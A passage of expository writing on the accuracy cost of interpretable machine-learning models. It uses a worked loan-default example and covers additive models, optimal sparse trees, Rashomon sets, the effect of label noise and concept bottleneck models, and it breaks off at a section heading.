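Here β₀ is the starting score for everyone, *f*ᵢ is the curve for feature *i*, and *g* converts the predicted outcome to a scale on which scores can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, that scale is the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of default. Logistic regression is the case where every curve is a straight line. In a generalized additive model the curves can bend, so a second missed payment may add more risk than the first, and income may stop mattering above some level.

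Suppose the bank fits such a model and refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 25 per cent. With invented scores, the applicant's case looks like this:

| Fact | Her value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | −2.2 |
| Missed payments in the past year | 2 | +1.2 |
| Debts as a share of income | 50% | +0.6 |
| Income | 30,000 | +0.1 |
| Years in the same job | 6 | −0.3 |
| Total | | −0.6 |

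A total of −0.6 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^0.6), or about 35 per cent, so the bank refuses her. The missed payments count most against her. If the curve for debts is at +0.1 when debts are 40 per cent of income, paying her debts down to 12,000 would lower the total to −1.1 and the probability to just under 25 per cent, and she would get the loan. The table resembles the feature list that SHAP produces for a black box, but the model makes its prediction by adding up these numbers, so there is no doubt that they describe the calculation correctly.

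### How the Explainable Boosting Machine finds the curves

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is an additive model that learns a curve for each feature by boosting, which means building a model out of many small corrections. It starts by making the same prediction for every case. Then it takes one feature, fits a tiny decision tree that uses only that feature to predict the remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It does this for each feature in turn, then repeats the cycle. *InterpretML* (2019), which describes the software, recommends up to 5,000 passes through the features with a learning rate of 0.01, so that each tree makes only a hundredth of the correction it could. It also recommends repeating the procedure on 100 resamples of the data and averaging the resulting curves.

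The finished model may contain hundreds of thousands of trees, far more than a typical random forest. A person can still read it because each tree uses only one feature, and all the trees for that feature add up to a single step-shaped curve. A random forest's trees mix features, so they don't add up to one curve per feature.

An additive model treats each feature separately, so it can't express an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial data. In one test, the outcome follows a sine curve in one feature when a second feature is positive and a cosine curve when the second is negative. An additive model averages the two curves into one and accounts for 73.1 per cent of the variance in the outcome.

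The EBM handles interactions by ranking pairs of features by how much each pair would reduce the remaining error, then adding the best pairs as extra terms *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ). A person reads each term as a heat map instead of a curve. In the artificial test, pairwise terms raised the share of variance explained to 97.9 per cent. They helped less when the choice of curve depended on two other features at once, raising the share from 47.6 to 71.1 per cent. In the loan model, a pairwise term might add 0.4 for applicants who have both missed two payments and owe more than 40 per cent of their income.

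### Trees that are as small as possible

An ordinary decision tree grows greedily. It makes the split that best separates the cases now and never goes back, so an early choice can force many later splits to make up for it. Optimal sparse trees come from a search over whole trees, which looks for the tree *T* with the lowest value of

$$\text{error}(T) + \lambda \cdot \text{leaves}(T),$$

where λ is the charge for each leaf, or final box into which the tree sorts cases. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf must correct more than 1 per cent of the training cases to be worth adding.

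There are far too many possible trees to try them all, so the search calculates the lowest score that any completion of a partly built tree could reach. If that score is worse than that of the best tree found so far, the search discards the partial tree and all its completions. Seminar slides from appliedAI, a German AI organisation, describe the same kind of search for rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules, and put the practical limit at about 30 features.

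Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested one such program, Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, against ordinary greedy trees. The optimal trees had far fewer nodes and classified almost as well, but they took roughly a hundred times longer to train. Billa and colleagues call the extra time an "interpretability tax". They capped each final training run at 300 seconds, so the extra time would matter little to a lender that retrains its model once a month.

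### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin calls the general trade-off a myth. She argues that on well-prepared data with meaningful features, complex classifiers, such as neural networks and boosted trees, often show no significant difference in performance from much simpler ones, such as logistic regression and rule lists. She allows that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, but says she has not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and financial risk.

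Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be rearrested after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. A program called CORELS found those rules through a search of the kind described above. She also points out that long questionnaires are prone to typing errors. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, about 73 per cent (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake.

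This is strong evidence that courts gain no accuracy from using COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about complex models in general, since COMPAS is opaque partly because its owner keeps it secret, and a more accurate black box might exist. Rudin also cites broader evidence that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict new arrests about equally accurately, across many definitions of the outcome and many types of crime.

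Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid supports her objection to comparing models on a fixed dataset. Her team predicted failures from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. The team made larger gains by correcting the data after reading the models. An analyst could train a black box on the corrected data, which would remove the interpretable models' advantage, but the most accurate models the team found in that project were sparse.

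*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls it almost "magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets. One likely reason is that when outcomes depend partly on chance, many different models have nearly the same accuracy.

### Simple baselines on seven datasets

Logistic regression and single trees are the simplest models Rudin's claim covers, so they test it severely. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares them with several black boxes, including XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The scores below are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each category, then averages those scores. A perfect score is 1.

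| Task | Cases | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Income above a threshold | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam e-mail | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Type of forest | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
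| Phase of a gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

On credit risk, XGBoost leads logistic regression by 0.015, a small gap for a dataset of 1,000 people, and logistic regression beats the random forest (0.657). In the two bottom rows, the better interpretable model trails by about 0.10 and 0.19, gaps too large to attribute to noise.

Rudin's condition about meaningful features doesn't obviously explain the pattern, because the forest data contain meaningful features such as elevation and slope. It may matter more that forest type can be predicted fairly well from terrain, while repayment depends on events that aren't in any loan file. With half a million cases and a predictable outcome, a flexible model has plenty of real detail to learn. Better preparation of the columns might also narrow some of the gaps, particularly for logistic regression, which is sensitive to how an analyst codes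 them.

*The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* starts from the opposite view to Rudin's. The 2025 abstract says that lenders turned to tree ensembles because they predict better than logistic regression, and it treats the loss of interpretability as the drawback. The German credit scores suggest that lenders can lose little accuracy by staying with logistic regression, although even a small improvement may be worth money to a lender with millions of customers.

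### Additive models against black boxes

Elhadri and colleagues did not include an additive model, so their results don't cover the strongest readable models. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each model's settings extensively, using 68,500 model runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

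The finding that there is no strict trade-off is evidence against the belief that only a black box can be highly accurate. Black boxes could still be slightly more accurate on average, or much more accurate on a few datasets.

Billa and colleagues' study is much larger, with 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, and 79 classification datasets, where it predicts one of two categories. They tuned every method separately for each dataset, with up to 50 trials. But they included no black boxes, so their results rank readable models against each other and cannot measure the price of readability. (Their count of sixteen methods is nine for regression plus seven for classification, and four methods appear in both groups.)

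The EBM came first in both regression and classification. In regression it had a clear lead in average rank. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, followed by two other flexible methods, and plain linear models came near the bottom. In classification the EBM led only slightly, and most of the other methods were too close together to rank. A bank might therefore lose little accuracy by using logistic regression for a yes-or-no decision, but it could lose a lot by using linear regression to predict the size of its losses.

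Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but fell behind on large ones. The formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, and more training time didn't help. Billa and colleagues suspect that the program penalised complexity too heavily. If so, keeping the formulas simple reduced accuracy on large datasets more than it helped by making them easier to learn.

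Their comparison also shows how much tuning can affect a ranking. An earlier study found that a neural additive model called IGANN could outperform the EBM, but Billa and colleagues usually found the reverse. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which allowed the EBM no interactions.

*Interpretability-by-Design* reports a clearer lead for black boxes. XGBoost beat an additive model with no pairwise terms on 12 of 14 regression datasets and 5 of 10 classification datasets. No model was tuned for individual datasets, and tuning could have widened or narrowed the gap, but the contrast between regression and classification matches what Billa and colleagues found among readable models.

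*Interpretability-by-Design* introduces CALM, a model that can give a feature several curves and uses simple conditions to choose between them. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at commuting times, and another for days off. CALM matched or beat XGBoost on 6 of the 10 classification datasets but on only 3 of the 14 regression datasets.

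CALM has a setting that limits how many conditions can apply to one curve. Changing it shows a trade-off in measured numbers, which DARPA's chart lacked. The table covers the 12 regression datasets on which XGBoost led. Its middle column shows how much of XGBoost's lead over the plain additive model CALM recovered, as a median share.

| Conditions allowed per curve | Share of the lead recovered | Median number of interactions to follow |
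|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 37% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 49% | 9.6 |

Accuracy rises with complexity in this family of models. But adding the third condition closes less of the accuracy gap than adding the second did, and it doubles what a person has to keep track of.

### Tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons use XGBoost or a similar model as the black-box benchmark. That is no longer a safe choice for small tables because of tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. The best-known, TabPFN, can take a bank's past loans and a new application as input and predict the new loan's outcome without separate training on the bank's data. The version released in 2025 handles up to 10,000 cases, and its successor, TabPFN-2.5, handles up to 50,000.

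*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.047, so TabPFN's lead is modest but probably real. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), however, the newer TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on four of eight medical datasets and lower on the other four. Its largest deficits were on two sets of intensive-care records, where it scored 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 and 0.759 to XGBoost's 0.792.

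In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN with an EBM on small regression datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than 10 features. They ranked six models on each dataset by average absolute error, so a model that came first every time would have an average rank of 1. TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the EBM 2.26, XGBoost 3.30, linear regression 4.33 and single decision trees 4.78.

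In this comparison, the interpretable model, the EBM, ranks above XGBoost, the usual black box, but below the new one. Ranks don't show the size of the gaps, and a model can come second on every dataset by a very small margin. The datasets are also small enough for XGBoost's flexibility to be a handicap, which may be why the EBM does better against it here than the plain additive model did in *Interpretability-by-Design*.

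The EBM also used information from TabPFN, the model it was compared with. Jia and colleagues first fitted TabPFN to each dataset and used a post-hoc method to find which combinations of features mattered to its predictions. They then gave the EBM the four combinations that came up most often. Breiman did something similar with his hepatitis data. The bank can use an opaque model to find useful combinations of features and still make its decisions with a model that people can read.

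TabPFN remains hard to explain. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that researchers have very limited understanding of how such models compute their predictions. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents a version that produces a score for each feature with each prediction, and reports no loss of accuracy or speed. The scores give an applicant a list of what counted in her case, but not a curve on which she could look up what would happen if her debts were lower.

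### Can people read these models?

All these comparisons sort models into readable and opaque, usually by type. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, questioned the practice of declaring a class of models interpretable and then optimising within it. They asked whether all models in all such classes are equally interpretable. Their examples of classes that researchers had declared interpretable include gradient boosted trees, which serve as the black box in most of the tests above.

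The simplest reason to doubt that these models are interpretable is their size. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. In the experiments in *Interpretability-by-Design*, the EBM with pairwise terms had about 15 heat maps on average, plus a curve for every feature. Elhadri and colleagues describe their own model, XNNTAB, as fully interpretable, and it nearly matches the black boxes on most of their datasets. It is a neural network that adds up internal features, each of which they describe with a short rule. But a person must inspect an average of 19 rules to understand one credit decision, and 115 to understand one prediction on the forest data. The rules are also partial and post-hoc, so they may misrepresent the internal features.

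Pairwise terms cause a subtler problem. For any function *h* of the first feature,

$$f_1(x_1) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = \big[f_1(x_1) + h(x_1)\big] + \big[f_{12}(x_1,x_2) - h(x_1)\big].$$

The same model can be written in different versions that always give the same predictions but divide them differently among features and combinations of features. If one version of the loan model assigns 1.2 to the applicant's missed payments and 0.4 to the combination of missed payments and debts, another could assign 1.6 to the missed payments and nothing to the combination. Software can pick one version by convention. Even if it picks the first, the 0.4 belongs to both features jointly, so a bank that wants a single score for each feature has to divide it with a method such as SHAP, which the readable model was supposed to make unnecessary.

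*Interpretability-by-Design* reports a small user study which suggests that these difficulties matter in practice. In the study, 25 people answered questions about how changing the hour would affect predicted bicycle rentals. They answered 54 per cent correctly using CALM's curves, but only 34 per cent using the main curve and heat maps of an additive model with pairwise terms. The 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning did no better with the heat maps, answering 30.8 per cent correctly, compared with 65.4 per cent with the curves.

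The researchers were testing their own invention, and they showed everyone the two models in the same order, so practice may explain some of the difference. They also didn't test a black box with a post-hoc explanation, which might have scored even lower. But the low score for the heat maps is a problem for the claim that models can be accurate without being harder to understand, because the additive models that come closest to black boxes in accuracy generally use pairwise terms, which are what the heat maps show.

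Researchers at Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg (OVGU) and the University of Würzburg similarly argue that a model can be mathematically interpretable without being explainable to the people who use it, according to OVGU's summary, *Research paper published in IJIM*. They also find that algorithms fall into three groups that differ somewhat in performance, rather than along a continuous trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

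Even a model with one curve per feature can mislead when features overlap. Suppose every applicant's monthly repayments are exactly 2 per cent of her debts. The bank's model could then add 0.6 to an applicant's risk score for her debts and nothing for her repayments, or the reverse, or 1.4 for her debts and −0.8 for her repayments. All three versions predict the same outcome for everyone. In the last one, however, higher repayments seem to make a borrower safer, and an analyst who looked only at the repayments curve could easily believe it.

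Real features rarely overlap perfectly, but when they nearly do, chance differences in the sample can decide which version of the model the program finds. Refitting the model on different parts of the data helps check for this. In five such fits of CALM on each of 24 datasets, the conditions attached to a feature were the same every time for 71 per cent of features. Two banks with similar customers and equally accurate additive models could therefore refuse the same applicant and give her different main reasons. Each explanation would be faithful to the model that produced it, but she could not tell from either one whether her debts or her repayments make default more likely.

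## Why would a simple model match a complex one, and when would it not?

Two banks can build equally accurate models that yield different reasons for their decisions, because many models often fit the same data well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted seven kinds of model to loan data that the credit-scoring company FICO provided for a competition. Six of them, including boosted trees, an eight-layer neural network and logistic regression, predicted default with an accuracy between 72.0 and 73.8 per cent. But the models relied on different facts. Scrambling the figures for how much of their credit limit borrowers were using raised the prediction loss of logistic regression by 23 per cent but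 did not change the loss of an additive risk model.

Whether a dataset has an accurate model that people can read depends on how many accurate models it has, how close the readable models are to the rest, and how much chance affects the outcome.

### How many models are good enough?

As before, let *F* be all the models the bank could use and *G* the ones a person can read. Write *L̂*(*f*) for the average loss of model *f* on the training data, where a higher loss means worse predictions, and *f̂* for the model in *F* with the lowest loss. For a chosen margin θ, the Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio are

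$$S_\theta = \{f \in F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{\text{size of } S_\theta}{\text{size of } F}.$$

If the loss is the error rate and θ is 0.01, the set holds every model within one percentage point of the best, and the ratio is the share of all models that are this good.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the trade-off using the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy meets a threshold set by θ. Accuracy and interpretability conflict when the set contains no interpretable model, and the size of the conflict is the accuracy lost by using one anyway. Whether they conflict therefore depends on θ. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, proves within one formal framework that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is strictly fairer and more accurate. A simple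 model can still be in the Rashomon set, because the improvement in accuracy can be as small as a thousandth of a point.

The size of the test sample gives the bank one guide to choosing θ. If a model gets 80 per cent of 1,000 test loans right, the standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1.3 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 77.5 to 82.5 per cent.

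Testing two models on the same loans allows a more precise comparison, because only the loans that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that, of 1,000 loans, both models are right on 750, only model A is right on another 55, and only model B is right on another 45. A scores 80.5 per cent and B scores 79.5. The standard error of the difference is √100/1000, or one point, which is as large as the difference itself, so the bank can't tell which model is better. This doesn't prove that the models are equal, because with the same proportions in 100,000 test loans, the standard error would be 0.1 points and A would be clearly ahead.

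### From many good models to a readable one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019) that under certain conditions a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. Their proof uses a distance between models, such as the largest difference between their predictions on any case.

1. Take a complex class *F* and a simple class *G* inside it, such as deep trees and short ones.
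2. Around a model in *F*, draw a ball of radius δ, which contains every model within distance δ of it.
3. Fit as many non-overlapping balls as possible inside the Rashomon set of *F*, and call their number *B*.
4. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ. Each ball then contains a simple model, namely the one near its centre.
5. The balls lie inside the Rashomon set, so these simple models are good. The balls don't overlap, so there are at least *B* of them.

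The proof also assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that similar models have similar losses. For some constant *K*,

$$|\text{loss}(f) - \text{loss}(g)| \le K \cdot \text{distance}(f,g).$$

If the loss is the squared error of a predicted probability, *K* = 2 is large enough. Two models whose probabilities never differ by more than 0.01 then have losses within 0.02 of each other. Suppose the best loss is 0.160 and θ is 0.030, so the Rashomon set includes models with losses up to 0.190. If a model has a loss of 0.165, no model in the ball around it can have a loss above 0.185, so the whole ball is inside the Rashomon set.

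These steps concern the training data. Standard learning theory extends the result to new cases, because simple classes overfit less.

An analyst can check the smoothness condition mathematically. Squared error meets it, but a count of mistakes does not, because a tiny change in a score can move an applicant across the cutoff. The analyst can also measure the size of the Rashomon set for some model classes. The program TreeFARMS lists every good sparse tree for a dataset, and random sampling gives estimates for larger classes. Nobody can observe the corresponding set for new cases, but Semenova and colleagues prove that any fixed model in one set is likely to be in a slightly larger version of the other.

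The closeness condition in step 4 is the hardest to check for models that people can read. Any function with values between 0 and 1 lies within 0.01 of one that takes only 50 values, but the regions where those values apply may have any shape. If the regions must form a fixed grid over *d* features, the guaranteed error for *N* regions shrinks only in proportion to *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. With ten features, halving the guaranteed error takes 1,024 times as many regions.

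Rudin and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that simple trees are close to complex models, because trees can approximate any function and every boosted model is equivalent to some deeper single tree. They add that short trees stay closer to complex ones if the analyst has kept the complex ones from overfitting. However, a single tree that reproduces hundreds of boosted trees may be just as unreadable as they are. The assumption has to hold for trees short enough to read, and often the only practical way to test it is to look for an accurate one.

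A second theorem drops the closeness assumption and treats *G* as a random draw of *m* models from *F*. If the Rashomon ratio is *r*, the chance that *G* includes a good model is roughly 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With a ratio of 1 per cent and 500 simple models, that chance is over 99 per cent. But the largest ratios that Semenova and colleagues measured, among trees seven levels deep, were around 10<sup>−37</sup> per cent. At that ratio, a 99 per cent chance would require more than 10<sup>39</sup> simple models. The researchers acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class at random. The tiny ratios suggest that simple models do well when they are well placed among the complex ones, not because good models are common.

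### Similar scores as a clue

Measuring a Rashomon set takes a lot of computing, so Semenova and colleagues looked for a sign of a large one that takes less computing to detect. They ran logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, which separate the categories with a flexible boundary, on 38 tabular classification datasets. They then estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 seven-level trees for each split of the data, with θ set at five percentage points.

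Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms scored within about five points of each other, and their scores held up on new data. This is the basis for the rule of thumb that if very different algorithms do about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

The rule can fail, because some datasets with small ratios also produced similar scores, though Semenova and colleagues suggest that their measurements may have understated some ratios, for instance where features overlapped. The algorithms might also all have found much the same model. An analyst can check this by counting the cases on which their predictions differ. Five points is also a wide margin, so a lender that cares about differences of half a point learns little from this level of agreement.

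If one of the algorithms with similar scores is already readable, as logistic regression was on the FICO data, the bank can use it and doesn't need the theorem. The clue is more useful when every model with a good score is opaque, or when the bank wants a shorter model than the readable one it has.

### Why noise favours simpler models

Whether a borrower repays depends partly on chance, since she may lose her job next month. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that such noise leads to simpler models in four steps.

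1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. If a model is wrong on a share *e* of cases, and chance then flips each outcome with probability ρ, its error rate becomes

$$e' = e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,e.$$

With *e* = 0.10 and ρ = 0.20, the error rate rises to 0.26. The variance of the loss on one case, *e*(1 − *e*), rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

2. Higher variance allows a wider gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new cases.
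3. The analyst sees this gap when testing the model on held-out cases, and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, so the analyst may find an even simpler one among them.

The evidence for the last two steps is mostly experimental. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, the tree depth that performed best on held-out cases decreased. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models was larger in simpler classes of trees and linear models. After they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good four-level trees rose on average, even though the class of trees stayed the same.

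Noise in the outcomes may help a simple model match a complex one. By the formula in step 1, flipping a share ρ of outcomes multiplies the gap between two models' error rates by 1 − 2ρ. With 20 per cent flipped, a five-point advantage becomes three points, so more models fall within any given margin of the best.

Semenova and colleagues count both random job losses and clerical errors as noise, but the smaller gap is a reason to think that the bank loses less by using the simple model only if the noise comes from job losses. If borrowers lose their jobs at random, the complex model's real advantage is three points. If clerks recorded some repaid loans as defaults, the complex model is still five points better at predicting what borrowers actually did, and the bad records hide part of its lead.

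They conclude that in fields such as lending and criminal justice, the belief that black boxes are likely to be more accurate is false. The four steps alone don't support a conclusion that strong. The gap in step 2 shrinks as data accumulate, so a lender with ten million past loans might have no reason to simplify. The simpler class in step 3 may also be a boosted model with fewer trees, which is still too large to read.

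### When a readable class has the wrong shape

How much accuracy a bank loses by using a readable model also depends on which type of readable model it chooses. Suppose the bank asks applicants whether they have a job and then checks a payroll register. An application is honest exactly when the applicant's yes or no matches the register, and the four possible combinations are equally common.

An additive model accepts an application as honest if its total score *s* is above zero. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, any additive score satisfies

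$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0),$$

because each side contains the starting score twice and every other score once. To classify all four combinations correctly, both totals on the left would have to be positive and neither on the right could be. That is impossible, so an additive model gets at most three combinations right, or 75 per cent of cases. The score 0.5 − *x*₁ + *x*₂ reaches that limit.

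A two-level tree classifies every case correctly by splitting on the applicant's answer, then on the register, and accepting if they match. Requiring an additive score instead lowers accuracy by 25 points. An additive model with a pairwise term would also classify every case correctly.

Noise reduces the additive model's disadvantage but doesn't remove it. If chance flips 20 per cent of the outcomes, the tree is right 80 per cent of the time and the best additive score 65 per cent. Additive scores still don't come close enough to the right rule to meet the closeness condition.

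A linear model has the wrong shape for predicting rearrest, as Rudin points out, because risk should fall with age and then level off.

### When enforcing interpretability helps and when it hurts

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show how requiring readable models can raise or lower accuracy. They assume only that someone has sorted the models into readable and unreadable before seeing the training data, and they leave interpretability itself undefined. They then compare two algorithms that pick the model with the lowest training error, one choosing from all the models, *F*, and the other from only the readable ones, *G*.

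Let *f̂* be the first algorithm's choice and *ĝ* the second's, and write *E* for the error from learning in each class. Splitting each model's error into a cost of restriction and a cost of learning, as before, gives

$$R(\hat g) - R(\hat f) = \underbrace{\min_{g \in G} R(g) - \min_{f \in F} R(f)}_{\text{added by the restriction}} - \underbrace{(E_F - E_G)}_{\text{saved in learning}}.$$

The balance can change with the amount of data, as these invented figures show in percentage points.

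| | 1,000 past loans | 100,000 past loans |
|---|---|---|
| Error added by the restriction | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Error from learning, all models | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Error from learning, readable models | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Effect of requiring a readable model | 2.0 fewer errors | 1.6 more errors |

The errors from learning fall tenfold because a standard bound on them shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The bound also depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. When the number of training cases is far above the VC dimension of *F*, using a smaller class can barely reduce the errors from learning. The restriction then lowers accuracy by about as much as the error it adds, which may be large or negligible.

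This analysis explains how studies that find a trade-off and studies that find none can both be right, but it can't predict the result for a new dataset because the bank doesn't know the best error rate in either class of models. It also treats readability as a yes-or-no property of a whole model, although people differ in what they can read and may only need to understand one decision.

### Finding the simple model

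Even when a good simple model exists, it can be hard to find. This is true of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold. For example, a bank might refuse anyone who has missed two payments and has high debts, or who is bankrupt and has no job, or who is new to the country and has no guarantor.

Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs that no efficient algorithm can always learn a rule in this form, assuming, as most computer scientists believe, that certain hard problems have no fast solution. But any such rule can be rewritten as a long list of three-way alternatives, all of which must hold, and an algorithm can learn that list quickly when some rule in the original form fits the data perfectly. With 20 yes-or-no features, the algorithm has 40³, or 64,000, possible alternatives to consider. Requiring the original form adds no error here, because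 both forms can express the same decisions. The readable form takes more computing time to learn, while the long form needs more training data and is harder to read.

Greedy tree programs, which choose one split at a time, can miss good models. In the job and payroll example, half the applications are honest. Splitting them by either answer alone leaves half of each group honest, so the first split doesn't improve accuracy and a greedy program may never reach the second. Rudin and colleagues report that CART, a tree program from 1984, rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different subsamples. If such a program fails to find a good short tree, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

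Searching for the best simple model is provably hard in the worst case, but on real tabular data it often finishes quickly. On the FICO data, an optimal-tree program took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree with about 72 per cent accuracy, close to that of the black boxes. Finding every good model takes much longer than finding one, but Rudin and colleagues say that current programs can do it in minutes for most problems of reasonable size, at least with sparse trees, additive models and scoring systems. They recommend fitting black boxes first to see what accuracy is attainable, then trying to match it with a modern interpretable method. One tree program takes its candidate splits from boosted trees, so it has fewer possibilities to search.

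### Clean labels and raw inputs

The case for simple models is weakest when chance plays little part in the outcome. Rudin and colleagues note that the Rashomon set, the group of models that predict about equally well, can be extremely small when a complicated function determines every label without noise. A black box's own decisions are labels of this kind, so a simple surrogate will usually imitate it imperfectly, even where an equally simple model could predict real repayments as well as the black box does. A bank may therefore find it easier to replace its black box with a readable model than to build a readable model that describes it accurately.

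A problem with little noise can still be easy. Almost any method can read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of images, because the categories lie far apart. But low noise can give complex models another advantage. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a class of models contains a nearly perfect one, the error from learning may shrink in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* training cases, instead of 1/√*n*. Restricting the choice to simple models that all make some mistakes can lose this faster rate, and that loss may outweigh the benefit of having fewer models to choose from.

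Photographs have little noise in their labels, but each pixel means little on its own. Rudin observes that a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, so the label doesn't depend on chance. Moving the chair slightly can change thousands of pixels without changing the label, so a short rule about individual pixels is unlikely to come close to any accurate classifier. Semenova and colleagues caution that the seven-level trees they used to represent complex models of tabular data may not suit images. A short rule for recognising chairs would have to refer to legs, seats and backs, which another model would first have to find in the pixels.

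## What does a readable design cost in image and language models?

*Interpretable Machine Learning* points out that in sound and text, as in photographs, a single bit or word is not useful on its own. Keeping the model small doesn't help, because if a classifier used only five pixels of a photograph, nobody would understand why those five mattered. A readable model must first build meaningful parts from the raw data, and its accuracy depends on how strictly its decisions must rely on those parts.

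### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes its decision in two steps. A network *g* takes an image *x* and gives a score to each item on a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as "black wings". A second model *f* then decides from those scores alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

The scores are the explanation, and a user can change them. A radiologist who sees that the network has scored an artefact as a bone spur can correct the score and get a new diagnosis. Researchers call this an intervention.

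Early versions from 2009 were less accurate than networks that go straight from pixels to answer, which gave concept models a reputation for trading accuracy for readability. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried again with modern networks. One task was to grade arthritis in about 36,000 knee x-rays, using 10 clinical concepts. The other was to name the species in about 12,000 photographs of birds, with 200 species and 112 concepts such as wing colour. They trained the models in three ways:

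- Independent training teaches *f* from the true concept labels, separately from *g*.
- Sequential training teaches *g* first, then teaches *f* from *g*'s scores.
- Joint training teaches both at once, minimising the error on the task plus λ times the error on the concepts.

| Model | Error in x-ray grade | Birds misnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
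| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and two of the three versions were slightly more accurate than the standard network. On the bird images, it lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. Koh and colleagues conclude that there was no trade-off overall, though they acknowledge some on the birds.

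The last row is a fairer comparison, because concept labels are extra information that the standard network never received. A network that learned from the same labels but didn't have to base its decisions on them misnamed 16.2 per cent of the birds. Even the joint bottleneck's error rate was 3.7 points higher.

Only part of such a model is readable. The first step is a large neural network in both cases. The second step is a weighted sum of concept scores for the birds, much like the additive loan model, but a small neural network for the x-rays. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, note a similar limit in systems that pass a network's outputs as symbols to a logical reasoner. The explanation is faithful to the reasoning over the symbols but doesn't cover how the network produced them.

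### Hidden information in the scores

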